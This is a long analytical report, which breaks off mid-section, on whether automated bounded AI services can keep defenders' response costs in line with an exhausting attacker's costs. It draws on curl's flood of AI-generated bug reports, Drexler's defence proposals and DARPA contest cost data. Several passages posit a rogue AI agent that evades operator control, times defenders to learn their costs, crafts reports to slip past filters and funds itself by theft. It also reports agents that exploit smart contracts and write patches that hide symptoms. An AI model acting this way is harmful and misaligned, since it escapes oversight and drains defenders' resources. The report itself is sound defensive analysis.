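# Can automated defensive services keep the cost of responding in line with the cost of attacking?

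## What is an exhaustion strategy, and what are bounded defensive services?

Economic exhaustion is a strategy of making the defender spend money, staff time or computing power faster than it can sustain, so that the attacker wins without breaking through its defences. It suits an attacker who has less money than the defender but can produce attempts cheaply. The attacker here is a rogue agent, an AI system that pursues its own course of action outside the control of any authorised operator. Most of the usable figures on the cost of responding to attacks come from software security, where defenders have recorded the hours and money they spent, so applying them to a rogue agent is always an inference.

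The curl project, which maintains a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, shows the mechanism on a small scale. Its security team of seven reads reports of possible flaws, which anyone with a chatbot can produce in seconds. Project lead Daniel Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, July 2025) that each report occupies three or four team members for thirty minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. The project had averaged about two reports a week that year, and eight came in the week before he wrote. Only about one in twenty of the year's reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability. A single bad report can use up the three hours a week that some members might have for curl.

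The false reports are laborious to dismiss because they look like genuine work. In a later talk, *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg described long, elaborate texts that cite invented function names or warn about common, harmless uses of a standard C function. A maintainer has to check each claim by hand. By the time of the talk, the project had closed its bug bounty, which had paid over 90,000 dollars for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019.

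The attack cost, *a*, is what one more attempt costs the attacker. For a false report, this is a prompt and a little computing, and Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI* (2025) put the barrier to generating a report that seems valid at zero. The marginal response cost, *r*, is what one more attack costs the defender to handle, including human time and expected damage. Damage is included because a tired reviewer who closes a genuine report as false leaves the flaw open, so a quick response that is often wrong may still have a high *r*. The fixed cost, *F*, is what the defender pays once, however many attacks arrive, such as the cost of building a filter for incoming reports. The cost-exchange ratio is *r* divided by *a*. Assuming a false report takes its sender a minute, curl's figures put the ratio between 90 and 720 in working time alone.

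A rich organisation can lose ninety to one on every exchange and carry on, provided the attempts are few enough for its budget. But whatever its budget, a defender is also limited by throughput, the number of cases it can finish in a given time. The curl project, for example, could not go from seven people who know its code to seventy within a week.

In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg himself compared the reports to an attack, writing that "We are effectively being DDoSed", a reference to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with more requests than it can answer. Yet most of the people sending these reports were probably not attacking anything. Stenberg thought that many of them sincerely believed they were helping and that others were after the bounty, which is why he considered dropping the reward. Dropping it would not deter a rogue agent whose goal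 was to use up the team's hours. A ban would not stop such an agent either, since a banned reporter can open a new account the following week. The curl case is therefore an example of exhaustion at low volume and largely without intent. A deliberate attacker could presumably do worse, but we can't tell from this case how much worse.

### One task, one budget, then stop

The remedy under examination is to have bounded services do much of the responding. A bounded service is an AI system that performs one defined task within a fixed budget of time, computing power and permissions, and then stops. For example, a service that decides whether a particular report describes a real flaw might be allowed to read the source code, but not to change it or write to the reporter. It would stop after two minutes, even if its verdict was "unclear". An open-ended agent with the goal of keeping curl secure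 would instead choose its own subtasks, could always find a use for more computing power and wider access, and would never finish.

The bounds limit what the machine's part of a response can cost, which matters directly for *r*. They are also supposed to make the defence safe to run. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI services since the 2010s, argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that completing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, and that doing it well means consuming fewer resources. A system with such a task has little reason to gather power or protect its own existence. A bounded service may still be extremely capable at its one task, since the definition doesn't limit capability. Whether the bounds would hold against an adversary that studies them is a separate question.

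This report discusses four kinds of service. Triage means sorting incoming reports or alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are. A triage service for curl might first check whether the function named in a report exists, which would filter out the most obvious fabrications with very little work. Verification means checking whether a claim, a patch or an action is what it is said to be. In Drexler's example, an AI system writes software together with a mathematical proof that the software is correct. A checking program then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI system.

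A patching service writes a code change to fix a confirmed flaw, runs the project's tests and hands over the result. The curl project uses AI for some of this work. Stenberg reports in a set of slides that curl has fixed more than a hundred issues found by AI tools and that AI review bots give a fast first opinion on proposed changes, but that a human still has to filter, assess and fix. How much patching can help also depends on what is being patched. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect that AI will "eventually, probably" favour the defence, especially in phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to patch and verify. They are less hopeful about the cars, fridges and electrical transformers now connected to the same networks.

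Finally, interception means stopping an attack in progress before it reaches its target. Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, imagines AI systems that monitor gene synthesis everywhere and step in before anyone can make a pandemic organism. Although the task is narrowly defined, the service would operate worldwide, and Drexler concedes that intervention on this scale immediately suggests dystopian prospects.

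### Drexler's prepared world

The argument that services like these could hold off hostile AI predates the current flood of reports. Drexler makes it in section 32 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argues that a well-prepared world, able to deploy equally capable security services, need not be vulnerable to takeover by a superintelligent agent whose goals conflict with human ones. He is responding to the common assumption that such an agent could amass power and take over the world by physical means.

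Drexler argues that AI services can reach a superintelligent level before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. People can then use those services to prepare defences before such an agent exists to interfere. He draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of "superpower" for abilities that far exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Because this definition is relative, an agent has no superpower at hacking or strategy, however intelligent it is, if the defenders are equally capable.

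Drexler proposes four steps:

1. AI systems compete in designing attacks (the red team) and defences (the blue team). The exercises can use simulations whose physics favours the attacker, while the defence receives "arbitrarily large, highly-asymmetric quantitative advantages".
2. The defenders deploy the resulting security services in advance, with more than adequate physical and computing resources.
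3. Continuing surveillance of the physical world establishes a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could do.
4. Continuing security measures forestall the threats that remain. Crude measures might need strong interventions or strict limits on everyone's physical resources; Drexler expects well-designed ones to manage with milder interventions that fit the situation.

Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and says that it raises more questions than it can explore. The sketch depends on two demanding conditions, ample resources and unopposed preparation. On resources, he writes that a civilisation could mobilise potentially enormous, even "literally astronomical" means for the purpose.

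He does not consider how much each attack costs to answer. An advantage in resources protects the defender only when it is large in relation to the cost-exchange ratio. If a defender has a thousand times the attacker's budget, but each attempt costs two thousand times as much to answer as to make, the attacker can exhaust the defender's budget by spending half of its own. The rough upper figure for curl, 720, is within a factor of three of that ratio. Section 32 contains no estimate of either the defender's advantage or the cost-exchange ratio.

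Drexler's own later view also casts doubt on the condition of unopposed preparation. Four years after the report, he judged that language models had made general agentic systems more directly accessible than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely. His review did not summarise section 32 or its neighbours, which he considered either outside the article's focus or too broad and forward-looking, but his judgement still bears on that section. If capable agents arrive together with the defensive services, the defender has to prepare while under attack. An exhaustion strategy is well suited to that situation, because it makes a team spend hours dismissing false alarms instead of building defences.

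Drexler's later writing on defence relies even more openly on scale. In a footnote, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) calls the concept of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it tacitly assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on roughly the same scale, whereas AI will make massive asymmetries feasible. His closest answer to the worry about costs is therefore that a defender who can outbuild the attacker by a wide enough margin need not care which side the technology favours. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how wide the margin must be and how long the defender would have to keep paying. A commenter on the LessWrong post *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, paraphrasing Drexler, says that every type of exchange has some ratio of offence to defence costs, and suggests that better verification could loosen the historical tie between building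 up defence and building up offence. That would make it easier for states to expand their defences, but it would not make any single response cheaper.

Drexler has become more insistent that defence is needed. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) argues that even a guaranteed method for making AI systems behave well would not be enough, because incompetent or malicious people could still build something dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, now reasons in a similar way. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 7 September, he wrote that powerful AI will be necessary "to protect against rogue agents in real time". Pachocki is an interested party, and he offered this as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Neither his passage nor Drexler's section estimates what the defence would cost.

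### Two ways for response costs to follow attack costs

A defender that wants its response costs to scale with the attacker's costs has two options. The first is to try to lower the cost of every response, *r*, towards the attacker's cost, *a*, by replacing hours of human reading with seconds of machine time, until the number of attempts no longer matters.

Or it can accept that some responses will always be costly, and reserve them for attacks that are costly to mount. It then gives low-cost attempts low-cost responses, and escalates a case (passes it from an automated service to a costlier service or a person) only after the attacker has also had to spend something. Stenberg's rule of May 2025 works roughly like this. Anyone who reports a flaw in curl must say whether they used AI, and those who did can expect a series of follow-up questions meant to show that an actual intelligence is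 behind the report. Drexler's fourth step is somewhat similar in preferring mild, situation-dependent measures, but he would adjust the response to what people find acceptable and to overall effectiveness, and does not mention the attacker's costs.

In practice the two approaches combine. At curl's 2025 rates, the team would need 150 to 1,200 person-hours to read a hundred reports. If a perfect automated filter passed on only the five genuine ones, the team would need 7.5 to 60 person-hours. But no filter is perfect, and an agent trying to use up the team's time would write its reports to pass the filter.

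Cheap responses fail when they are wrong too often, because the damage from the errors pushes *r* back up. Reserving the expensive responses fails when the defender cannot tell what an attack cost to mount. Maintainers could once ration their attention by a report's length and technical polish, which were fair signs of effort, but language models now produce both with almost none. A working proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can trigger the flaw, is a better sign because the defender can run it. But even real findings are getting easier to produce. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by April 2026 he was seeing less slop and many really good reports, and was spending hours a day on them. A defender who rations effort strictly by what the attacker has spent will also give too little attention to a serious flaw that an agent found for a few dollars.

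## When does a low cost per attack defeat an exhaustion strategy?

Whether a ratio like curl's is ruinous depends on the budgets of the two sides. Suppose that an attacker has a budget *A* and spends all of it on attempts that cost *a* each, so that it makes *A*/*a* attempts. A defender with a budget *D* pays its fixed cost *F* once and the marginal response cost *r* for every attempt. The defender outlasts the attacker if it can cover the total:

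*F* + (*A*/*a*)*r* ≤ *D*

Subtracting *F* from both sides and dividing by *A* gives the cost condition:

*r*/*a* ≤ (*D* − *F*)/*A*

The left side is the cost-exchange ratio. The right side is the defender's budget minus its fixed cost, divided by the attacker's budget. For example, if a defender with $10 million spends $2 million on filters and the attacker has $100,000, the defender can afford a ratio of up to 80. The lowest estimate for curl is 90, which would be slightly too high.

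A defender can use the same arithmetic to decide when a bigger fixed cost is worth paying. If each attempt costs ten cents, an attacker with $100,000 can make a million attempts, so spending another $1 million on filters is worthwhile only if it cuts the cost of each response by at least a dollar. The same filters would be a waste of money against a much poorer attacker.

American arms-control policy had a stricter test of this kind in the 1980s. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, set it out in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note*). New missile defences had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning so cheap to extend that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles. This roughly means a ratio below one, regardless of either side's budget.

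Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that the test assumes an adversary able and willing to keep spending, and that it leaves out the value of what is being defended. If the United States intercepted ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, he argues, nobody sensible would complain that the interceptors cost more than the missiles. Costlow argues for American missile defence, but his first objection is sound, and the cost condition addresses it by including *A*. His second helps less against exhaustion, because high stakes make a defender willing to pay more without making it able to. Nitze's stricter test is the right one where both sides can keep raising their budgets indefinitely, because a defender with a ratio above one then has to raise its budget faster than the attacker does.

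The condition is a considerable simplification. It treats *r* and *a* as constants, but the thousandth copy of an attack is usually easier to recognise than the first, and an attacker may try to raise *r*. It assumes the defender can spend its whole budget on one attacker, which hardly any defender can do. It also assumes the defender pays for damage from the same budget as salaries, although users may bear much of the damage.

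### The attacker picks the worst ratio

Most defenders face several kinds of attack, each with its own ratio of response cost to attack cost. For example, a defender might spend $2 for every $1 an attacker spends on false reports, and $40 for every $1 spent on fake intrusion alerts. If last year's attackers spent 90% of their money on reports and 10% on alerts, the average ratio was 5.8. At that ratio, an attacker with $100,000 would cost the defender $580,000, but one who spent the same amount entirely on alerts would cost the defender $4 million.

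This holds for any number of attack types. If the attacker splits its budget among them, the defender's variable cost is *A* times the average of the ratios, weighted by each type's share of the budget. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the attacker does the most harm by spending everything on the type with the highest ratio. The cost condition therefore has to hold for that ratio. In the example, halving the cost of answering false reports doesn't help against a well-informed attacker, but bringing the alerts down from 40 to 3 helps a great deal. After that, the two ratios are close enough that the defender has to work on both.

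An attacker needs to know the cost ratios to exploit them, a point Costlow also makes about missile defence. A defender's costs are mostly internal, but an agent could still learn something about them from outside, for instance by timing how long different kinds of report take to get an answer. The defender can also shut off a type of attack. If a project closes its reporting form, the attacker has to move on to the type with the next-worst ratio for the defender.

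There is some evidence that real attackers switch in this way. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to their objective. An attacker that wants to get into a software registry may find it cheaper to buy a stolen password or trick a maintainer than to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, abused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. These attackers wanted access, but it is fairly safe to infer that a rogue agent trying to exhaust a defender would switch as readily.

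A good defence can also make new kinds of attack worth inventing. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models this for future mobile networks as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. As the defender lowers the yield of the known routes, the less capable attackers drop out. But a capable attacker that stays gains more from finding a new route, because the gain is proportional to the difference between the squares of the new yield and the old one. If a new route yields 10, that difference is 36 when the known routes yield 8, and 84 when the defender has pushed them down to 4. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) has a related result for spending on AI. The more defence is in place, the more an attacker gains from AI that erodes it, although each further unit of attacker AI erodes less than the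 one before. Both models are theoretical, but they suggest that the ratio of response cost to attack cost may be worst for an attack the defender has not yet seen.

### What goes into a response

The marginal response cost has three parts:

*r* = machine cost + (escalation rate × human cost) + expected damage from misses

Suppose an attempt costs the attacker $0.10, the automated service spends $0.05 on it, and, for now, the service misses nothing. The service escalates 1% of cases to a person at $150 each, so human work costs an average of $1.50 per attempt.

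| | Machine cost | Human cost per attempt | *r* | *r*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.05 | $1.50 | $1.55 | 15.5 |
| Automation becomes free | $0.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 15 |
| Escalation falls to 0.1% | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.20 | 2 |

Making automation free would barely change the ratio, because machines account for only about 3% of the cost. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where speeding up one part of a program cannot reduce the total running time below the time the other parts take. Here, the total cost cannot fall below the cost of the people who handle escalated cases. Cheaper computing matters much only once escalation has fallen to 0.1%, when machine cost makes up a quarter of *r*. To bring the ratio down to one with automation still at $0.05, the service could send no more than one case in 3,000 to a person.

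The $150 is an assumption, though not an unreasonable one. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to validate a report of a flaw, at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $50 to $500 a report. They apply this range to the 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla after searching the Firefox browser for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla accepted 22 of the reports, and validating all 112 would alone have cost $5,600 to $56,000. They offer this as a sensitivity check, since neither company published the hours. They also conclude, consistent with the table, that as models make candidate reports cheaper to produce, validation, patch review and release work become the limiting cost.

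Escalating fewer cases can let more attacks through, and the third part of *r* counts the damage they do. Suppose that a missed attack does $100,000 of damage, which is about the cost of having a person read 667 cases at $150 each. Cutting the escalation rate from 1% to 0.1% then saves money only if fewer than one in 667 of the cases that no longer reach a person is a real attack that the service lets through. One miss in every 100,000 attempts adds a dollar to *r*, which raises the ratio in the last row from 2 to 12. Missed attacks may therefore be the largest part of *r*, and a defender that reports its cost per case without its miss rate leaves them out.

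### Money and throughput

The cost condition covers only money, so a defender can meet it easily and still lose. Suppose the attacker in the example makes 10,000 attempts a day, for $1,000. At an escalation rate of 1%, 100 cases a day go to people. Four analysts who each clear 24 cases a day finish 96, so the backlog grows by four a day. After a year it stands at 1,460 cases, and a new case waits about fifteen days before anyone opens it. A large bank could easily afford the $15,500 a day it would cost to handle every attempt, but the backlog grows without limit as long as the bank has only those four analysts.

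The queue grows when escalations arrive faster than people can clear them. In the example, the attacker reaches that point at 9,600 attempts a day, which cost $960. Making the automated service faster or cheaper doesn't change this threshold, but cutting the escalation rate to 0.1% raises it to 96,000 attempts a day, which cost $9,600.

A rich defender can hire more analysts. A fifth raises capacity to 120 cases a day, but the attacker can exceed that by making slightly more than 12,000 attempts, which costs another $200 a day. The attacker can do this within minutes, while the defender has to find and train someone. The estimate of 24 cases a day per analyst is also generous. If each case takes an hour, four analysts clear 32 in an eight-hour day, and the defender needs thirteen to keep up.

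Capacity must also exceed the average load, because cases arrive in bunches and a team that is always busy can't absorb a surge. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and a single server, the average number of cases in the system is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of capacity in use. That makes four cases at 80% of capacity, nine at 90% and ninety-nine at 99%.

The defender can also keep the queue short by dropping cases its analysts can't reach. In the example, it would drop 4% of escalated cases, which the service could not settle by itself. Some would be real attacks, so the shortage of analysts would add expected damage to *r*. Treating *r* as a constant is therefore reasonable only below the point of overload.

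### Attackers with an income

So far the attacker has had a fixed sum to spend. A rogue agent might instead earn or steal money as it goes, and then we have to compare what the defender can spend per day with *r* times the number of attempts per day. If an average attempt brings in at least as much as it costs, money no longer limits the attacker, but computing power, accounts and the supply of targets still do.

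Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in fellowship programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could reach that point. They used smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money, so the value of a flaw can be measured in dollars. In October 2025 they ran an agent based on GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, in a simulator. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 together, for an average net profit of $109 per flaw.

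Two finds are too few to establish a rate of return, and the calculation leaves out the researchers' own labour. Larger figures from the same field are weaker evidence of whether attacks are profitable. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent took $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 cases at $2.39 a case, but every case came from a contract that someone had already robbed. A real attacker would first have to pay to search all the contracts that turn out to be sound. Xiao and colleagues' benchmark, *SCONE-bench*, has the same limitation. They say it can't be used to work out a profit, which is why they ran the blind search.

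Defenders may also find it harder than attackers to cover their costs from the vulnerabilities they find. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) puts the break-even point at an exploit value of $6,000 for attackers and $60,000 for defenders.

Defenders can try to cut off attackers' income. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states that an attack is profitable only if the reward multiplied by the chance of getting past the defence exceeds the cost of the attack. By Xiao and colleagues' figures, blocking 6% of the thefts would have eliminated the profit. But they also found that the number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the search fell by as much, the defence would have to block 72% of the thefts.

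An agent trying to exhaust a defender does not need to profit from every attack. It could use the money from one kind of attack to fund another, so a defender that has made its own systems unprofitable to rob may still face attacks funded by robbing someone else.

### Sharing the fixed cost, and what more of it buys

Defenders can also pool their money. If *k* of them share a defence, each pays *F*/*k*, and the right side of the condition becomes (*D* − *F*/*k*)/*A*. A software project with $100,000 a year cannot afford a $10 million filter, but a thousand such projects could share one for $10,000 each. Pesoli and colleagues want the companies that depend on open-source software to fund this kind of work, since those companies have a direct interest in it. Sharing *F* does not reduce the human part of *r*, because each project's own few maintainers still have to read whatever the shared filter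 passes on to them.

Spending on *F* also has diminishing returns. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) considers a defender that tests its AI system in rounds and repairs what it finds. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, and each round finds any given unrepaired attack with a probability of at least ε. If repairs work and later updates don't undo them, the chance that any attack is left after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. With a thousand attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, the first 45 rounds remove about 900 attacks, the next 45 about 90, and the 45 after that about nine. If every round costs the same, removing an attack in the third set of 45 rounds costs about a hundred times as much as in the first.

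That is the favourable case, in which the list of attacks is fixed. Majumdar and Chavan also let the list grow without end, as it may when an AI system accepts longer inputs or gets new tools. The defence then eventually covers any given attack, but at every moment some attack remains uncovered. In the cost condition, *F* is therefore a recurring cost that the defender pays as its systems change.

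They also calculate the minimum a defender must invest to deter an attacker from searching for flaws. This kind of deterrence works on an attacker that wants to find flaws, but one that wants to use up the defender's time may benefit even from a search that finds nothing.

### When both sides invest more

AI is likely to make both attack and defence cheaper, which has much the same effect as giving both sides more money. Under the cost condition, this slightly favours the defender, provided that *F* doesn't grow. If both budgets in the first example double, the defender has $18 million left against the attacker's $200,000, and the highest ratio it can afford rises from 80 to 90.

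*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines the question more generally. Earlier writers often described the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, such as 3:1 if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio may change with the amounts spent. Their simplest example is a border wall. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a defender who doubles its spending and closes the gap gets far more than twice the protection.

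Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. In their model, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender hasn't found. Suppose a system has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, since the two have probably found different flaws. The number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when the defender has found all ten. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

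The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, that the two sides' discoveries are independent, and that finding the last flaw takes no more effort than finding the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for correlated discoveries or diminishing returns doesn't change the basic mechanism. Correlation would favour the defender, and they think that separate searches may well turn up the same flaws more often when done by automated tools than by people. New flaws are a more serious problem. They write that, in the long run, defenders would have to find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, but the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws are left. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result depends on companies investing in defence, which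 many may not do.

The later, defensive phase depends on saturation, meaning that the defender can eventually cover every point at which an attack might succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in a hundred gets through. If the attacker fires a thousand missiles instead of a hundred and the ship still fires two interceptors at each, ten get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation plausible but far from certain for swarms of drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several opponents in turn.

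An attack that exploits genuine flaws resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, since a program has only so many flaws and each repair removes one for good. False reports are closer to their missile case, because the supply is unlimited and dismissing one does not prevent the next. If the attacker sends ten times as many reports and the defender reads ten times as many, the defender is no closer to finishing and makes ten times as many wrong decisions. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not model attacks meant to waste effort, so this extension is an inference. It suggests that a defender cannot rely on growth in investment to handle a large volume of false reports, and has to lower *r* itself.

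## What does it cost to find and patch a vulnerability automatically?

When an attack exploits a flaw, a lasting response requires finding and fixing that flaw. The best record of what it costs to do this automatically comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended in August 2025.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the organisers' database and the teams' code. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and each entered an AI system that had to run without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organisers adapted real C and Java projects, including curl, into 53 challenges. They planted flaws in most of the challenges and wrote most of those flaws by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training.

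A system earned up to two points for a proof of concept, meaning an input that reliably makes the program misbehave, and up to six for a patch. A patch counted only if it stopped every proof of concept for the flaw that any team or the organisers had produced. Correctly judging whether a bug report was true earned up to one point. A "bundle" that correctly linked a system's findings about the same flaw earned up to seven points, and a wrong link lost up to seven. Slow submissions lost up to half their value.

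The rules penalised errors lightly. The organisers multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − *s*)^4, where *s* is the share of a team's submissions that were correct, so a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points. Those errors would matter much more to a maintainer who had to read every submission.

Andrew Carney, the contest's manager, reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws in the final and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 22 of 59 and patched 15, averaging two hours per patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing.

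By these counts, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%, because the organisers later decided that the final had contained 63 planted flaws. The systems' results did not change. The 68% is the share of all 63 flaws that were patched, although DARPA's text describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The 43 patched flaws are 80% of the 54 they found.

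The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, with 11 patched, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched. Neither explains the difference, but DARPA published its count while it was still reporting the flaws to maintainers, so the higher number may come from a later recount. Most of these flaws look minor. Of the 15 that Zhang and colleagues list in Java projects, 14 make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash it but does not by itself let an intruder in.

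### What $152 paid for

The contest's best-known figure is a cost of "about $152" per task, which DARPA compares with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define a task success as a proof of concept, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle. A bounty normally pays for one accepted flaw, but a system that did all four tasks for one flaw had four successes, which would come to $608 at $152 each.

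It isn't clear how the $152 follows from the published totals either. At that price, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes. The submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues give for each team imply about 431, or $833 per success. Dividing only the model fees by 431 gives $190, which is closer. DARPA may have left out computing costs and counted some duplicates as successes, but it has not published the calculation.

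A defender needs to know the cost of a repaired flaw. Dividing all the spending by the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched gives about $8,300. This overstates what a single system would have to spend, because seven teams worked on the same challenges. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply 99 correct patches for roughly 55 distinct flaws, including the unplanted ones. The same figures give a rough cost for each team, counting everything it spent, including on searches that found nothing:

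| Team | Total spending | Patches counted | Correct patches | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (winner) | $103,300 | 37 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 24 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 63 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 60 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 11 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 4 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 3 | 1 | $7,800 |

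Theori spent the least per correct patch, but it also submitted about two incorrect patches for every correct one. Not all of these would have harmed the software, since the rules also counted redundant patches as inaccurate, and Zhang and colleagues trace many of the errors to bursts of submissions on one or two challenges. Someone would still have to review them. At $150 per review, Theori's total is about $2,060 per correct patch and Trail of Bits' is about $2,270. Trail of Bits becomes cheaper once a review costs more than about $260.

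Together, the teams spent only 38% of their budgets, so money was not what held them back. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of concept for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed, though no attacker was trying to overload it. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software accounts for its low patch score. Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept working. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. For a defender under sustained attack, such stoppages matter more than the price of a patch, because a crashed system can't find or patch anything.

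### The cost of a correct patch

Zhang and colleagues also tested two ordinary patching agents on the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent designed for security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model by the time of the final, and tried to patch each flaw three times. The researchers gave them a working proof of concept and the crash log for each flaw, so the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves.

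The model fees were $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval. For 53 flaws, Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check, and MultiRetrieval did so for 57. The checks confirmed that the program compiled, the proof of concept no longer worked and the functional tests still passed. Two people then read the patches independently, which took two person-weeks. They rejected Claude Code's patches for 20 of the 53 flaws (37.7%) and MultiRetrieval's for 26 of the 57 (45.6%).

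After review, one agent had correct patches for 33 flaws, at $3.62 each in model fees, and the other had correct patches for 31, at $7.15 each. The two person-weeks of review would cost $8,000 to $20,000 at the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for expert work. That is 23 to 59 times the two agents' combined model fees, and it adds $125 to $312 to the cost of each of the 64 correct patches.

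Many of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. Where a program could get stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agents often just capped the number of repetitions. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, to the system software systemd, introduced a memory leak. A defender that skips the manual review saves at least $8,000 here but ships dozens of faulty patches, whose cost adds to the damage part of *r*.

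The contest systems had to work without a manual check. Their patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish, which tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches and may have had easier flaws to fix, so Zhang and colleagues do not credit its perfect score to this test alone.

Finding flaws can also be cheap if someone directs the search to the right place. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, on the parts of each project that contained a planted flaw. It found 34 of the 63 flaws in 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $450 at an assumed five cents an hour. The contest systems had to search everywhere, and computing made up 77% of their spending.

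The contest also included a test closer to curl's problem, in which the systems had to tell true bug reports from false ones. The organisers sent out eight true reports and five false ones. The best system got ten right, but 13 reports are too few to rank the systems' methods. Some teams accepted a report only when their system had a matching proof of concept, so they could confirm true reports but never dismiss a false one. Even so, Team Atlanta's system wrongly matched two of the false reports to real crashes.

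### Dividing by accepted findings

A defender who wants to compare such systems needs to count the human work along with the machine's. Pesoli and colleagues proposed a way to do this in May 2026. They divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

- Generation is the cost of the model and computing that produce candidate reports.
- Validation is the cost of reproducing the reports and removing duplicates.
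- Impact is the cost of establishing how serious a genuine flaw is.
- Remediation is the cost of preparing a patch, tests and an explanation.
- Triage, in their usage, mostly means the maintainers' work of setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it.

The cost per accepted finding is then:

(generation + validation + impact + remediation + triage) / (candidate reports × share that are genuine)

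The paper includes impact in its total cost but leaves it out of its formula for an accepted fix. This section includes impact because maintainers usually need to know how serious a flaw is before deciding what to fix first.

The example below uses Anthropic's search of Firefox, which produced 112 reports and 22 accepted flaws. The hours are assumptions, priced at $150 each. The $10,000 for generation is within the $5,000 to $20,000 range that Pesoli and colleagues use for a search of this size.

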